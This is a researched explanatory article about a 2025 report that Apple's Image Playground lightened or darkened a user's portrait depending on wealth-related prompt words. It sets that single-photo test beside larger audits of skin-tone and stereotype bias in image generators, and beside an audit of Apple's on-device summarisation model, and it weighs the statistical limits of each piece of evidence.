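# Apple's Image Playground and the change of skin tone between "affluent" and "poor" prompts (2025)

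## How did Image Playground make a portrait from a photo and a few words?

In early 2025, the machine-learning researcher Jochem Gietema tested Image Playground, Apple's app for generating images from descriptions and photos, by using the same photo of himself and changing only the words. His skin came out lighter for words such as "affluent" and "prosperous" and darker for words such as "poor" and "destitute", according to iDownloadBlog's *Image Playground exhibits racial biases when generating AI images from prompts* (2025). He could not reproduce the change with other photos.

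### The app at its release

Image Playground is part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for iPhone, iPad and Mac. Apple released it on 11 December 2024 with iOS 18.2 and the matching iPad and Mac updates, both as a standalone app and as a tool inside Messages, Freeform and Keynote (Apple, 2024). MacRumors' *Everything You Need to Know About Image Playground* explains that the image model ran on the device, so it did not send the user's words to a server. Such a model has to fit in a phone's memory and is usually much smaller than the image generators companies run in data centres.

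To make a portrait, the user picked someone from the People album and could choose which photo of that person to start from. According to MacRumors, the app worked from the angle, lighting and look of that one photo rather than an average of all the person's photos, so two photos of the same face produced different cartoon faces. The user then added a prompt, either a suggested concept (a theme, costume, accessory or place) or a short typed description. The app returned several images to swipe through and generated new ones whenever the user added or removed an element, as SlashGear's *Image Playground App On iPhone* describes.

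Apple deliberately made Image Playground's pictures look like cartoons. The app launched with two styles: Animation, which had a modern 3D look, and Illustration, which used simple shapes, clear lines and blocks of colour. A third style, Sketch, was to follow. PetaPixel's *Apple’s Text-to-Image AI ‘Image Playground’ Targets Fun, not Photorealism* contrasts this approach with that of Google and Samsung, which were working towards pictures that could pass for photographs. PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026) reports that photorealism came to the app only with a redesign that year.

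Apple said this limit was meant to avoid deepfakes, which are convincing fake pictures or recordings of real people. "You don't want to make it easy to make deepfakes," said John Giannandrea, the company's head of machine learning, in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence keeps AI-generated images playful to avoid deepfake risks*. Craig Federighi, who ran Apple's software engineering, added that Apple wanted no confusion between generated pictures and reality. The programmer Simon Willison also connected the limit to deepfakes when he wrote about the three announced styles. Axios' *Apple has a style problem* suggested that so narrow a choice of styles would also make trouble over bias less likely. Apple made no such claim, and it is doubtful, since a cartoon face still needs a skin colour, which the model has to supply.

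Gietema's portraits were head shots, cropped closely around the face. Apple did not explain the crop in its launch announcement. Because the frame has no room for a house, a car or a full suit of clothes, a word such as "affluent" can affect little except the hair, the collar, the background and the face.

Apple blocked many prompts. For a forbidden word, the app displayed the message "Unable to use that description" and an undo button. MacRumors found that it rejected "murder", "dead", "shotgun", the names of several countries and words for drugs, but accepted "pistol". Some accepted words had little effect, such as "blood", which produced a red-tinted background but no blood. Sparks, in *Apple's Image Playground*, recounts that he could not even get the beta version to make a picture of a friend holding a Mac mini, one of Apple's own computers. MacRumors thought Apple had learned from other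 companies' image tools, which people had used to make pictures of drugs and Nazis. Words for wealth and poverty got through, as Gietema's pictures show. This is unsurprising, because such a filter stops words that are objectionable in themselves, and "poor" is an ordinary adjective.

A user without a photo could still put a person in the picture. Snell (2024), in *Appearance*, says he missed the option at first because Apple had placed it in a corner of the person picker, under the label "Appearance". The user chose one of five skin tones and then one of three collections of sample faces, which seemed to range from mostly women, through a mixture, to men. Even within a single set of results, Snell found young women, older women, young men and people of various racial groups.

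The picker shows that Apple thought users might want to set skin tone, but Snell describes the five tones only for these generic figures. When the user supplied a photo, the model had to estimate skin tone from the picture. This is difficult because a light-skinned face in a dim room and a darker face in sunlight can produce much the same colour values.

### How a diffusion model follows a photo and a prompt

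Apple's image generator was a diffusion model (Apple, 2024). A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a prompt, a photo or both.

Training runs in the opposite direction. Engineers take a finished picture *x* and mix it with random noise *n*:

noisy picture = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

The picture is almost clean when *a* is close to 1 and only noise when *a* is close to 0. A neural network receives the noisy picture and estimates the noise in it, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the noise actually added. To generate a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it and repeats. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) reports tens to hundreds of passes for each image. Since each run normally starts from fresh noise, the same photo and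 words produce somewhat different portraits each time.

Words enter through the training pictures' captions. The network receives the caption along with the noisy picture, and its estimates come to depend on which pictures tend to go with which words. On its own this dependence is often too weak to satisfy users. Engineers therefore use a technique called classifier-free guidance, in which the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

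guided estimate = E(no text) + w × [E(text) − E(no text)]

A weight *w* of 1 leaves the estimate made with the prompt unchanged, and a larger weight pushes the picture further towards features associated with the words. For Stable Diffusion 3, a widely used image model, *Generative Models* (2026) gives 50 steps per picture and a weight between 2 and 5.

Portrait editing, which means making a new picture of a particular person from a photo and words, has two sources of guidance. In 2022 Tim Brooks, Aleksander Holynski and Alexei Efros published *InstructPix2Pix*, a method for editing a picture by written instruction, and gave each source a weight of its own:

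guided estimate = E(no photo, no text)
+ p × [E(photo, no text) − E(no photo, no text)]
+ t × [E(photo, text) − E(photo, no text)]

The first line represents what the network would draw without a photo or text. The bracket after *p*, the photo weight, is the change from adding the photo. The bracket after *t*, the text weight, is the further change from adding the words. One network can supply all three estimates because Brooks and colleagues left out the photo, the text or both in a small share of the training examples. They got their best results with a text weight between 5 and 10 and a photo weight between 1 and 1.5. A high *p* keeps the picture close to the original, while a high *t* makes it follow the instruction more fully but resemble the original less.

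Apple has not said that Image Playground used this formula. A generator can take in a face in other ways, for example as a list of numbers that describes its features. But any generator that uses both a photo and a prompt has to make the same trade-off, and the 2022 formula is a simple illustration of it.

### How a word can reach the face

If training pictures captioned with "affluent" or similar words show lighter faces more often than other pictures do, the model learns to associate those words with lighter skin, as well as with good tailoring and tidy hair. Nobody has to write a rule for this to happen, and ordinary captions don't mark which part of the picture a word refers to. The association may instead be with lighting. If pictures of rich people are more often brightly lit studio portraits, using "affluent" in a prompt will brighten the whole image, including the face.

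An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the weights. Each noise estimate amounts to a guess at the finished picture, and the formula blends these guesses in the same proportions as the noise estimates, so we can follow a single feature, such as skin lightness. Suppose lightness runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white), the person's real value is 50, and the network's guess with neither photo nor text is 60. The photo weight is 1 throughout.

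| | Guess from photo alone | Guess from photo and "affluent" | Result at text weight 1 | Result at text weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo | 50 | 52 | 52 | 60 |
| Ambiguous photo | 56 | 60 | 60 | 76 |

With the clear photo, the word moves the guess by only two points, which few people would notice, but the heavier text weight turns those two points into ten. The ambiguous photo leaves the first guess nearer to the network's default face and lets the word shift it further. If "poor" shifts the guess equally far in the other direction, the "poor" results at text weight 5 are 40 with the clear photo and 36 with the ambiguous one. Raising the photo weight to 2 would bring the clear "affluent" portrait back to 50 but the ambiguous one only to 72, because the ambiguous photo barely moves the guess from the default, which gives the weight little to multiply. A real generator repeats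 the blend for the whole picture at every step, starting each time from the previous result, so a single calculation like this can't give the final colour.

This mechanism is possible, but no one has shown that it produced Gietema's pictures. Some details fit it. Gietema wrote that in some images it was as if the app "doesn't know what facial features are present in the image." The early Animation style generally drew faces crudely, with blunt hair, strong contrast and unnatural features, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Brings Major Improvements to Image Playground*, which compares it with the next year's version. If Gietema's photo happened to suit the model badly, that would also explain why other photos did not bring out the change. Luck in the starting noise would explain this too, and the portraits alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

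An earlier image editor showed the same general pattern. Brooks and colleagues, who built it, warned that it had inherited biases from the data and models behind it. For example, it linked profession with gender, so an instruction that named only an occupation could change the apparent sex of the person in the photo.

In the current version of Image Playground, if the description does not match the chosen person, the app follows the photo, according to Apple's *Create original images with Image Playground on Mac*. This rule does not necessarily stop a word like "affluent" from influencing the portrait, because the word does not contradict anyone's face.

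Studies that compare skin tone across many portraits need a fixed scale because "lighter" and "darker" are imprecise. The Monk Skin Tone scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten steps, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

### What Apple has disclosed

Apple has not published the design or training data of the image model in the 2024 app. Its 2024 introduction describes two language models at length, mentions the image model in one clause, and promises more information later. The document lists avoiding "stereotypes and systemic biases" among Apple's principles, but it reports tests only of the language models. Apple (2025) mentions more than 10 billion pairs of images and text, which were used to train models that interpret images rather than draw them.

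When Apple introduced its third generation of models, it described the image model behind the 2026 redesign, which runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers, in a separate paragraph. Even there, Apple names its training data only by broad type: public information, licensed or purchased data, open-source data, data from dedicated studies and synthetic data. Outsiders therefore do not know how the 2024 app encoded a face, how heavily it weighted the prompt, or whether it added words to the prompt before passing it to the model. They also cannot count how often a word like "affluent" appeared with a light-skinned face in Apple's training pictures.

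## What did Jochem Gietema test, and how much can it show?

Gietema published the test on his own blog while he was machine learning science lead at Onfido, a company that checks people's identities from a photo ID and a selfie. The post went up no later than 18 February 2025, when iDownloadBlog reported on it.

### One photo and six contrasts

Gietema gave Image Playground one photo of his face and first showed 24 of the portraits it produced. He wrote that in some images "my skin tone gets significantly darker, and my hair changes quite a bit".

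He then kept the same photo and compared prompts on six themes: wealth, sports, jobs, music, dance and clothing. iDownloadBlog reports which way skin tone changed for wealth and calls the other results "similar". Attack of the Fanboy's *Apple's Image Playground Has Racial Bias Issues* gives the direction of the change for most of the other themes, but neither article describes the clothing results.

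| Theme | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | affluent, rich, successful, prosperous, opulent | poor, impoverished, needy, indigent, penniless, destitute, disadvantaged |
| Jobs | investment banker | farmer |
| Music | classical music | rap |
| Dance | ballet | not reported |
| Sports | not reported | basketball |
| Clothing | not reported | not reported |

According to Attack of the Fanboy, basketball and rap "often" led to darker skin, so some of those portraits presumably did not fit the pattern. iDownloadBlog's captions show each list of wealth words as a single prompt. If Gietema entered them that way, the portraits can't show which word changed the skin tone, and a string of synonyms may well change a picture more than one adjective would. Some of the words also describe more than money, such as "disadvantaged", which people often use to describe racial minorities.

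Gietema added that he could not reproduce the results with other photos, which limits what his one set of portraits can show about the app in general. If "affluent" lightened the face in four photos out of five, three more photos would all fail to show the change less than 1% of the time. If it lightened the face in only one photo out of five, this would happen about half the time. Even a few failures are therefore strong evidence against a large effect on faces in general, but weak evidence against an effect that depends on the photo. Gietema did not give the number of attempts, so we can't be more exact.

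### How the press told it

Neither article mentions the failed attempts with other photos. iDownloadBlog wrote that the app "suffers from clear racial and social biases" because it struggles to identify skin tone and hair texture. Misreading skin tone and linking it to wealth are separate faults. They can occur together, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other. An app that misreads a face can make the skin too light or too dark whatever the prompt. For skin tone to change with wealth or poverty, the prompt's wording must also affect the image.

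Attack of the Fanboy went further and wrote that the app struggles "especially for people with darker skin". Gietema's test can't support that claim, which would require comparing lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. The article cites "RPP" as its source, not Gietema's blog, so its writer may have worked from someone else's summary and never seen the caveat.

A smaller distortion concerns Apple's motives. Gietema's post lists two safety features of the app in the exact words of a review, Axios' *Apple Intelligence's images* (2024). The reviewer judged that cartoon styles rule out realistic deepfakes and that a frame limited mostly to faces leaves fewer chances for bias to show. iDownloadBlog then wrote that the app draws only cartoon faces "to minimize any biases", which implies that Apple chose the style to reduce bias and not to avoid deepfakes.

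Neither article includes a comment from Apple, and the company does not appear to have responded to the post in public. Apple later changed the app. With iOS 26, in 2025, the portraits began to show more varied hair that matched the user's photos better, according to MacRumors. MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* (2026) reports that the redesign announced in June 2026 also lets users edit existing photos from a description. There is no sign that Gietema's test prompted either change. Anyone who types his prompts into the redesigned app will be testing a different model.

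### Chance, choice and a single face

Gietema used the same photo for "affluent" and "poor", which is the best feature of the design. Because the pose, the lighting and his real skin colour didn't change, a difference between the two portraits must come from the words or the random starting noise.

Random variation is a serious alternative explanation, because Gietema's first 24 portraits already differed in skin tone. Two portraits could therefore differ even if the words had no effect on skin. The usual way to test for this is to make many portraits with each prompt, rate the skin in each one on a fixed scale such as the Monk Skin Tone scale, and check whether the gap between the two averages is large compared with the spread within each group. Gietema did not measure tone. Judging by eye is also risky because a bright studio background can make a face look paler, and a picture of a farmer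 may show a suntan. Both would be effects of the words, but they would not mean that the model had changed the person's race.

Other users complained about identity drift, an unrequested change in a person's recognisable features. In *Image Playground App Bug* (2025), a thread on Apple's support forum from the same week as the press reports, a user objected that choosing a new background theme also changed the person, although the source photo stayed the same. Two months later, in *Incorrect image while using Image Playground* (2025), a man with a buzz cut wrote that the app kept giving him "cheesy puffy hair". These are anecdotes, but they show that the app could alter a face in ways unrelated to wealth or race.

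A few portraits can easily be mistaken for a general pattern. In the MacRumors forum thread *Image playground why does it add 10 or 20 years*, woolypants reported that the app consistently gave a middle-aged couple grey hair, lines and tired eyes. woolypants attributed this to bias in the training. Someone else in the thread had seen the app turn a middle-aged sibling into a child and make their father older and their mother younger. This second report suggests that the app is simply bad at depicting age, although the first alone would lead one to conclude that it makes people look older.

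The number of attempts matters for the same reason. In PhoneArena's *Hands on with Apple's new Image Playground app*, a reviewer typed "human hand" and got seven normal results, then an eighth with six fingers. If one hand in eight comes out wrong, a tester who stops at seven has a 39% chance of seeing no fault.

What about the fact that Gietema had six contrasts and not just one? Suppose, generously, that all six matched the stereotype, including the clothing pair. If the words had no effect, if each contrast was equally likely to go either way, and if the six were independent of one another, the chance of this would be

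(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

This looks like good evidence, since many scientists treat anything below 5% as worth reporting. But the figure holds only if Gietema settled on the six contrasts before he saw any results and then reported all of them. If he tried more and kept those that showed something, the relevant figure is the chance of finding at least six matches among all the contrasts he tried:

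| Contrasts tried | Chance of at least six matches |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 14.5% |
| 10 | 37.7% |
| 12 | 61.3% |

With twelve contrasts, someone looking for six matches will probably find them even if the words have no effect. Choosing among portraits also makes chance matches more likely, and a user naturally picks the most striking of the images the app offers. If Gietema had made each comparison twice and kept whichever result fitted the stereotype, each theme would have had a 3/4 chance of a match, and all six would have matched about 18% of the time.

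There is no evidence that Gietema did any of this, and someone who wanted to exaggerate would be unlikely to volunteer that other photos failed. The themes are also obvious choices, so he may well have picked them in advance. But iDownloadBlog describes him as using a series of prompts "to try to influence the skin tone", which sounds more like exploration than a fixed plan. Exploration is a good way to find a problem, but the 1 in 64 figure doesn't apply to a result found that way.

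It is also doubtful that the six themes are independent tests. Investment bankers are usually rich, so the jobs contrast partly repeats the wealth contrast. All six themes also used the same photo. If something about that photo made Gietema's skin tone ambiguous to the model, it would have affected every comparison, and adding more themes without more faces would not fix that.

### The MIT student and the roll of a die

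People had already argued about a very similar case in 2023, involving Playground AI, a start-up's image tool unrelated to Apple's app. Rona Wang, an Asian American and recent MIT graduate who was about to return for a graduate degree, uploaded a picture of herself in an MIT sweatshirt and asked for "a professional LinkedIn profile photo". The tool produced an almost identical picture, except that her face now had lighter skin and blue eyes, according to The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more 'professional.'* (2023). She posted the two pictures on Twitter on 14 July, and they spread widely.

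Wang told the Globe that the program might have given her a white woman's features by chance, or because the "professional" people in its training pictures were mostly white. She did not want to "jump to conclusions that this AI must be racist", but she thought bias was a problem and worried about what would happen if a company used such a tool to pick the most "professional" job candidates. She also says in PetaPixel's *Asian MIT Student Asks AI for a Pro Headshot, Gets Turned White* (2023) that no AI photo generator or editor had yet given her a usable result.

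Suhail Doshi, Playground AI's founder and chief executive, replied to her on Twitter within two hours. He wrote that the models could not follow an instruction like hers, so the tool would "pick any generic thing based on the prompt". He added that the company was displeased with the result and hoped to fix it, and that the tool could not preserve a face's identity while restyling it. When the Globe sent him questions, he asked in reply whether he should conclude that a die was biased towards 1 if he rolled it once and got a 1. Some Reddit users made the same objection. One quoted the phrase "Evidence of systemic racial bias" and added, "Shows one result."

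Doshi was right that one result can't establish a tendency, but it is some evidence. A die that always lands on 1 is six times as likely to show a 1 as a fair die. If we thought there was a 1% chance that a die was loaded this way, a single 1 should raise that to about 6%. Publicity weakens this evidence. Many people were making LinkedIn portraits with AI that summer because of a TikTok trend, so some were bound to get odd results by chance, and the strangest were the most likely to spread.

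But Doshi's comparison fits badly with his own earlier explanation. If the tool picks something generic based on the prompt, and the generic face for a professional LinkedIn photo is white, then the outcome is not like a roll of a fair die. One can check this by running the same prompt again.

The programmer Dan Luu did this with his own face in *A discussion of discussions on AI bias*, which he drafted when the story broke and published a year later, in mid-2024. Luu, whose features are distinctively Vietnamese, used a winter photo in which his skin was light and Wang's prompt with "man" in place of "girl". Playground AI usually made him white. In one set of four portraits, three looked very European and one was ambiguous. In another set of four, nobody looked East Asian or Southeast Asian. When he used a summer photo in which he was tanned, the tool generally gave him a South Asian or Black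 face, occasionally a Chinese one, and never a Vietnamese one.

Luu also reports a test by Rob Ricci, who asked for LinkedIn pictures of professors in various subjects. The pictures for the first seven subjects, which included computer science, philosophy and nursing, showed 28 people, and Luu thought perhaps one or two were not white. Luu ran a similar test with a doctor, a lawyer, an engineer, a scientist, a journalist and a banker, and got roughly the same result. He says he did not select from the output of this test, but he did raise the image quality after two tries because he sometimes could not make out a person's ethnicity.

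These trials answer the complaint about relying on a single generated image. Playground AI repeatedly replaced Luu's features, and the replacements were not random. But the trials do not show that the word "professional" made his face white, because the same request turned the tanned photo into South Asian and Black faces. To isolate the word's effect, Luu would also have had to run each photo with a neutral prompt, and he does not report doing so.

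Gietema, by contrast, changed the words and kept the photo, but he reported no repeated trials, so we can't judge how much of the difference was luck. Luu's two photos showed that, in at least one image generator, the direction in which a face drifted depended heavily on which photo of the same man was used. That is one reason not to dismiss Gietema's portraits as a fluke just because other photos didn't produce the same result.

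## Do larger tests link words about wealth to skin tone?

Gietema made all his portraits from one photo and did not say how many times he tried. Researchers have since tested other image generators with thousands of pictures. None of them tested Image Playground, so their results can show how common it is for image generators to link words about wealth to skin tone, but not whether Apple's app did.

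### From "a poor person" to 93 stigmas

Most of this research concerns text-to-image generation, which makes a picture from words alone. In 2023 Federico Bianchi and colleagues published an early study, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. It linked the words "a poor person" to dark skin, according to Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion’s Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025). *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) reports that the study also found exaggerated racial and gender disparities in images from prompts that mentioned jobs or traits but no group, and that asking for the opposite of the stereotype helped little. This pattern is called stereotype amplification, meaning that the output ties a group to a role or trait more strongly than the real world or the training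 data does.

Wilson and colleagues prompted three versions of Stable Diffusion to draw people with each of 93 stigmatised identities, including low socioeconomic status, disability, illness and drug use. They made 50 pictures per prompt and always asked for a neutral background and daylight, to reduce the effect of lighting on skin colour. The newest version, XL, drew these people with skin about 21% darker than version 1.5 did, so newer models don't necessarily link poverty to darker skin less strongly. But the figure pools all 93 identities, including ethnic groups such as South Asian and Black people, so poverty may account for much of the difference or very little.

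### The same job, a richer or poorer family

*Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) is the closest large-scale counterpart to Gietema's wealth comparison. Colorism is unequal treatment by skin tone, within as well as between racial groups. The researchers asked three commercial generators for ID-card portraits of workers in 210 occupations, once "from a high income family" and once from a low-income one. Because each occupation appears on both sides of the comparison, a difference in skin tone can't arise merely because rich and poor people do different jobs.

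Every pair also had a stricter version, which asked for a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up. The test produced 2,520 portraits, of which 2,515 were usable. An AI model, GPT-5 mini, rated each face on the Monk scale, where higher numbers mean darker skin. If we count steps 1 to 5 as light, 96.4% of the high-income portraits had light skin, compared with 69.4% of the low-income ones.

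| Generator | Light skin, high income | Light skin, low income | Mean Monk step, high income | Mean Monk step, low income | Shift | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Image-mini | 97.9% | 59.7% | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.61 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100.0% | 83.7% | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Grok 2 | 91.4% | 65.0% | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The light-skin percentages depend on the cutoff for "light". Gemini's share of light faces fell by 16 points and Grok's by 26, although Gemini's average skin tone moved almost twice as far as Grok's. Most of Gemini's movement was below step 5, where it doesn't change the label.

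The last column puts the shift in proportion to how much the portraits varied anyway. Gemini's high-income portraits had a variance of 0.67 and its low-income portraits 1.26. The typical spread within a group is the square root of the average variance:

√((0.67 + 1.26) / 2) ≈ 0.98 steps

and the effect size is the gap between the means divided by that spread:

*d* = (4.42 − 2.88) / 0.98 ≈ 1.57

Researchers usually call an effect size above 0.8 large. If the tones followed bell curves, a random low-income portrait would be darker than a random high-income one about 87% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

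For all three generators, the whole distribution of skin tones moved in one direction, and a few extreme pictures did not produce the gap. Maurya and colleagues also calculated the earth mover's distance, the average number of steps the portraits would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. This distance would exceed the difference between the means if some portraits had to move towards lighter skin and others towards darker skin, but the two numbers are practically identical for all three generators.

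The stricter prompts reduced the shift from 1.65 steps to 1.43 for Gemini, from 1.69 to 1.52 for GPT-5 and from 0.95 to 0.64 for Grok. These reductions are small enough to be due to chance. Make-up and busy backgrounds are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, though neither version of the prompt kept the lighting constant.

On reference photographs of 19 people whose Monk values were known, GPT-5 mini's skin tone ratings were off by 0.93 steps on average, while those of 60 human volunteers were off by 1.46. Random errors mostly cancel out over the 840 or so portraits from each generator, so they are unlikely to explain a shift of one and a half steps. Errors that depended on the income depicted would remain, however. If the model tended to rate a face above a worn collar as darker, for example, its bias would add to the generator's. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that they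 tested the model's ratings only on photographs of real people and not on generated faces.

Skin tone also varied by job. Pharmacists, business analysts and data scientists were among the lightest, at about 3.5, while auto rickshaw drivers (5.58), herdsmen (5.50) and shepherds (5.33) were the darkest. This is weaker evidence about wealth than the income comparison, because an auto rickshaw suggests South Asia and a herdsman works in the sun. Oddly, all three generators also gave a "plumber junior" some of their lightest skin, which doesn't fit the pattern.

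Maurya and colleagues conclude that the generators "encode and amplify" stereotypes. Their data support "encode" better than "amplify". Showing amplification would require comparing the portraits with the skin tones of actual rich and poor people, or with the training pictures, and they did neither. They also gave the generators no photo, so an invented accountant could be given any skin tone, whereas Image Playground had a picture of Gietema's face as a reference.

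### The face a generator draws by default

Every prompt mentioned either a high or a low income, so we also can't tell whether "high" made faces lighter, "low" made them darker, or both.

Balestri tested prompts that give no hint of status or group. He used "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", adding only the word "photorealistic", and generated 400 images per prompt with both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5. Face-analysis software classed more than 96% of the 3,200 people as white. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 images, and 38 Black and 6 Asian people in GPT's. Such software can misjudge race, but hardly often enough to explain a result this lopsided.

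Balestri measured skin tone from the colour of the pixels, after masking out the eyes, lips and other features and correcting for the colour of the light. Depending on the prompt, the average skin tone on the Monk scale ranged from 3.4 to 3.9 for GPT and from 4.2 to 5.1 for Gemini.

These numbers can't simply stand in for the missing neutral condition, because the two teams measured different things. The Gemini model is the same one that Maurya and colleagues tested, and its neutral averages are much closer to their low-income mean of 4.42 than to their high-income mean of 2.88. If the measurements were comparable, this would mean that most of the difference came from "high income" making faces lighter. But Balestri noticed that the generators often gave women blush and warm make-up, which his method registers as darker skin, and 94% of Gemini's neutral portraits showed women. Separating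 the effects of "high income" and "low income" would require portraits from neutral, high-income and low-income prompts, all rated in the same way.

If the model's default face has light skin, portraits of dark-skinned people made from an ambiguous photo could also come out lighter, closer to that default.

### Editing real portraits

Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) came closer to Gietema's set-up in *Evaluating Demographic Misrepresentation in Image-to-Image Portrait Editing* because they supplied photos. They chose 84 portraits from FairFace, a public collection of faces, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two sexes and six age bands. They then applied 20 prompts to each portrait in three open-weight editors, which anyone can download and run, producing 5,040 pictures.

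Two AI models compared each edited picture with its original and rated the skin as lighter in 62–71% of the edits. The share was 72–75% for Black and Indian people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. The two AI models also rated the person's race as changed in 14% of the pictures of Indian people but only 1% of those of White people.

A shift towards a light default skin tone would produce this ranking, since darker faces would change more. The 44% for White people suggests that something else happened as well. Perhaps the editors tend to produce bright, even lighting, which makes any face paler. With only 12 source faces for each racial group, one or two unusual photos could also change a group's figure noticeably.

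General lightening is not the change that Gietema reported. If an editor made every face two steps lighter whatever the prompt, the "affluent" and "poor" portraits would both be lighter than the photo, and they would match each other. We can separate the two effects like this:

change with "affluent" = general drift + effect of "affluent"
change with "poor" = general drift + effect of "poor"

Subtracting one line from the other removes the drift and leaves the difference between the words, which is what Gietema's contrast is about. An average over 20 prompts mainly shows the drift. A generator can easily have both. It might lighten faces a little on average, lighten "affluent" faces more, and still darken "poor" ones.

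Seo and colleagues generated pictures that could be used to test this link. Separate prompts described a senior executive at a Fortune 500 company, a cleaner or janitor, a housekeeper, and a person in a place that offers free meals, to suggest economic hardship. Each prompt produced 252 pictures of the same 84 people, so the executive and cleaner pictures could be compared for each person. However, the appendices give no skin-tone results for individual prompts.

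Their results give only a hint. Skin became lighter in both of their broad categories, jobs and "vulnerability", so hardship does not seem to have darkened faces in general. But the "vulnerability" category combines free meals with wheelchairs, pregnancy and old age, and an average over ten such prompts could easily hide one that darkened skin. In one of the pictures they describe, a Black woman in her thirties was turned into an executive, and her skin changed from deep brown to medium tan and her braids to straight hair. They give no matching description of her as a cleaner.

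Human raters apparently saw much less lightening than the AI models did. Thirty people scored 500 of the edited pictures, with three ratings for each. On a scale where 3 means no change and 4 means slightly lighter, the human averages for the three editors ran from 3.18 to 3.22, while the AI averages for the same pictures ran from 3.46 to 3.64. Measured from 3, the human shift was between a third and two-fifths of the AI shift. Seo and colleagues describe the AI scores as a conservative lower bound on the changes people would notice, but for skin tone the AI scores show more change than the human scores.

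Even this comparison is uncertain. According to the main text, humans and AI models used the same scale, from much darker to much lighter. But in the appendix, humans are asked whether the skin tone changed "unintentionally", with answers from no to "yes, significantly". If the raters saw that version, their scores measure only how much the skin tone changed, not in which direction, so they can't be used to confirm or contradict the lightening. The raters also agreed only weakly with one another.

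In a side experiment, two of the editors followed gender stereotypes about occupations in 84–86% of cases, for example by drawing a man as the CEO whether the source photo showed a man or a woman. But many of the prompts also contained a pronoun that indicated the person's gender, so the experiment can't show how much the job title alone overrode the photo. In one prompt, a lawyer hires an assistant "because he needed help with cases", and an editor that draws a male lawyer is following the instruction.

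### An audit of Apple's language model

None of the studies of image generators covers Apple. The nonprofit AI Forensics did test an Apple model, but one that works with text. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) examines how Apple Intelligence summarises messages and notifications on the user's device.

The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes a test that used 200 fictitious news stories, each mentioning the main character's ethnicity. Each story had four versions, and the model summarised every version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. It kept the ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the character was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian. The model treated whiteness as a detail it could leave out, much as Balestri's generators treated it as the normal look of "a person".

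Another test had Apple's model summarize more than 70,000 short texts about two people with different jobs, such as a surgeon and a nurse, followed by a "he" or "she" that could refer to either. A faithful summary would keep the ambiguity. The model assigned the pronoun to one of the two in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. Random choices would follow them about 50% of the time, so the model's choices clearly favored stereotypes but were far from always matching them.

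In 900 further scenarios, about traits such as age, disability, religion and nationality, the model invented a connection 15% of the time, and 72% of those connections matched a stereotype. In one example, the original text was ambiguous about which of two clients had tested positive, but the summary attributed the result to the gay client. Google's Gemma3-1B, a model about a third the size, invented connections in only 6% of cases, 59% of them stereotypical, so small size alone is a poor explanation for the larger model's higher rate.

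AppleInsider objected that the test messages were artificial. AI Forensics acknowledges this, calling them "synthetic constructions designed to probe specific bias dimensions". People seldom send messages in which a pronoun could equally mean the doctor or the nurse, and when they do, the reader usually knows from context. This is a good reason not to treat 77% or 15% as the error rate on a real phone. The objection is weaker against the direction of the errors, because nothing in a message with two equally possible readings favors the stereotypical one. It hardly applies to the ethnicity test, which didn't depend on ambiguity.

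The audit is only indirect evidence about Gietema's portraits. Trail of Bits' *Understanding Apple’s On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024) counted at least five separate models in Apple's 2024 release. The one that writes summaries is a language model of about three billion parameters. It learned which words follow which, while an image generator learns which colours and shapes go with a caption. The summary model's tendency to drop the word "white" therefore doesn't show what skin tone the image model gives to "affluent", and the published results don't compare wealth with poverty. The audit does give some reason to doubt that Apple's stated aim of avoiding stereotypes was enough to keep them out of its models.

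## Is the change a fault, and how could a generator avoid it?

Whether a generator has made a mistake depends partly on what the user gave it. The prompt "a doctor" leaves the doctor's appearance open, so any one face is reasonable, and people can object only to the mix of faces across many pictures. A photo of Gietema leaves his appearance much less open. Arguments about bias in generated images often confuse these two cases.

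### Whom to draw when the prompt doesn't say

Many people think a model merely mirrors its training data. After an image generator made Rona Wang look white in a 2023 portrait, Luu found Reddit users arguing that most stock photos of professionals show white people and that Asians make up only 7.3% of the US population. He replied that an image search for such photos returns quite a few people who aren't white, and that he saw no reason to assume every request comes from a typical American.

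The population figure doesn't support the argument. A generator that mirrored a population with 7.3% Asian people would draw about 117 of them in 1,600 pictures of a person. In Balestri's test, Gemini drew none and GPT drew six. Unless the training pictures were far less varied than the population, these generators were exaggerating the majority's share.

Benjamin Reeseman, who commented on a draft of Luu's essay, defends mirroring for a different reason. People are mistreated because of their skin colour, and he would rather have generated pictures show this than have companies adjust the pictures and leave the injustice alone. But a generated portrait of a rich person comes with no note about injustice, and someone who needs a picture for a brochure will just use it.

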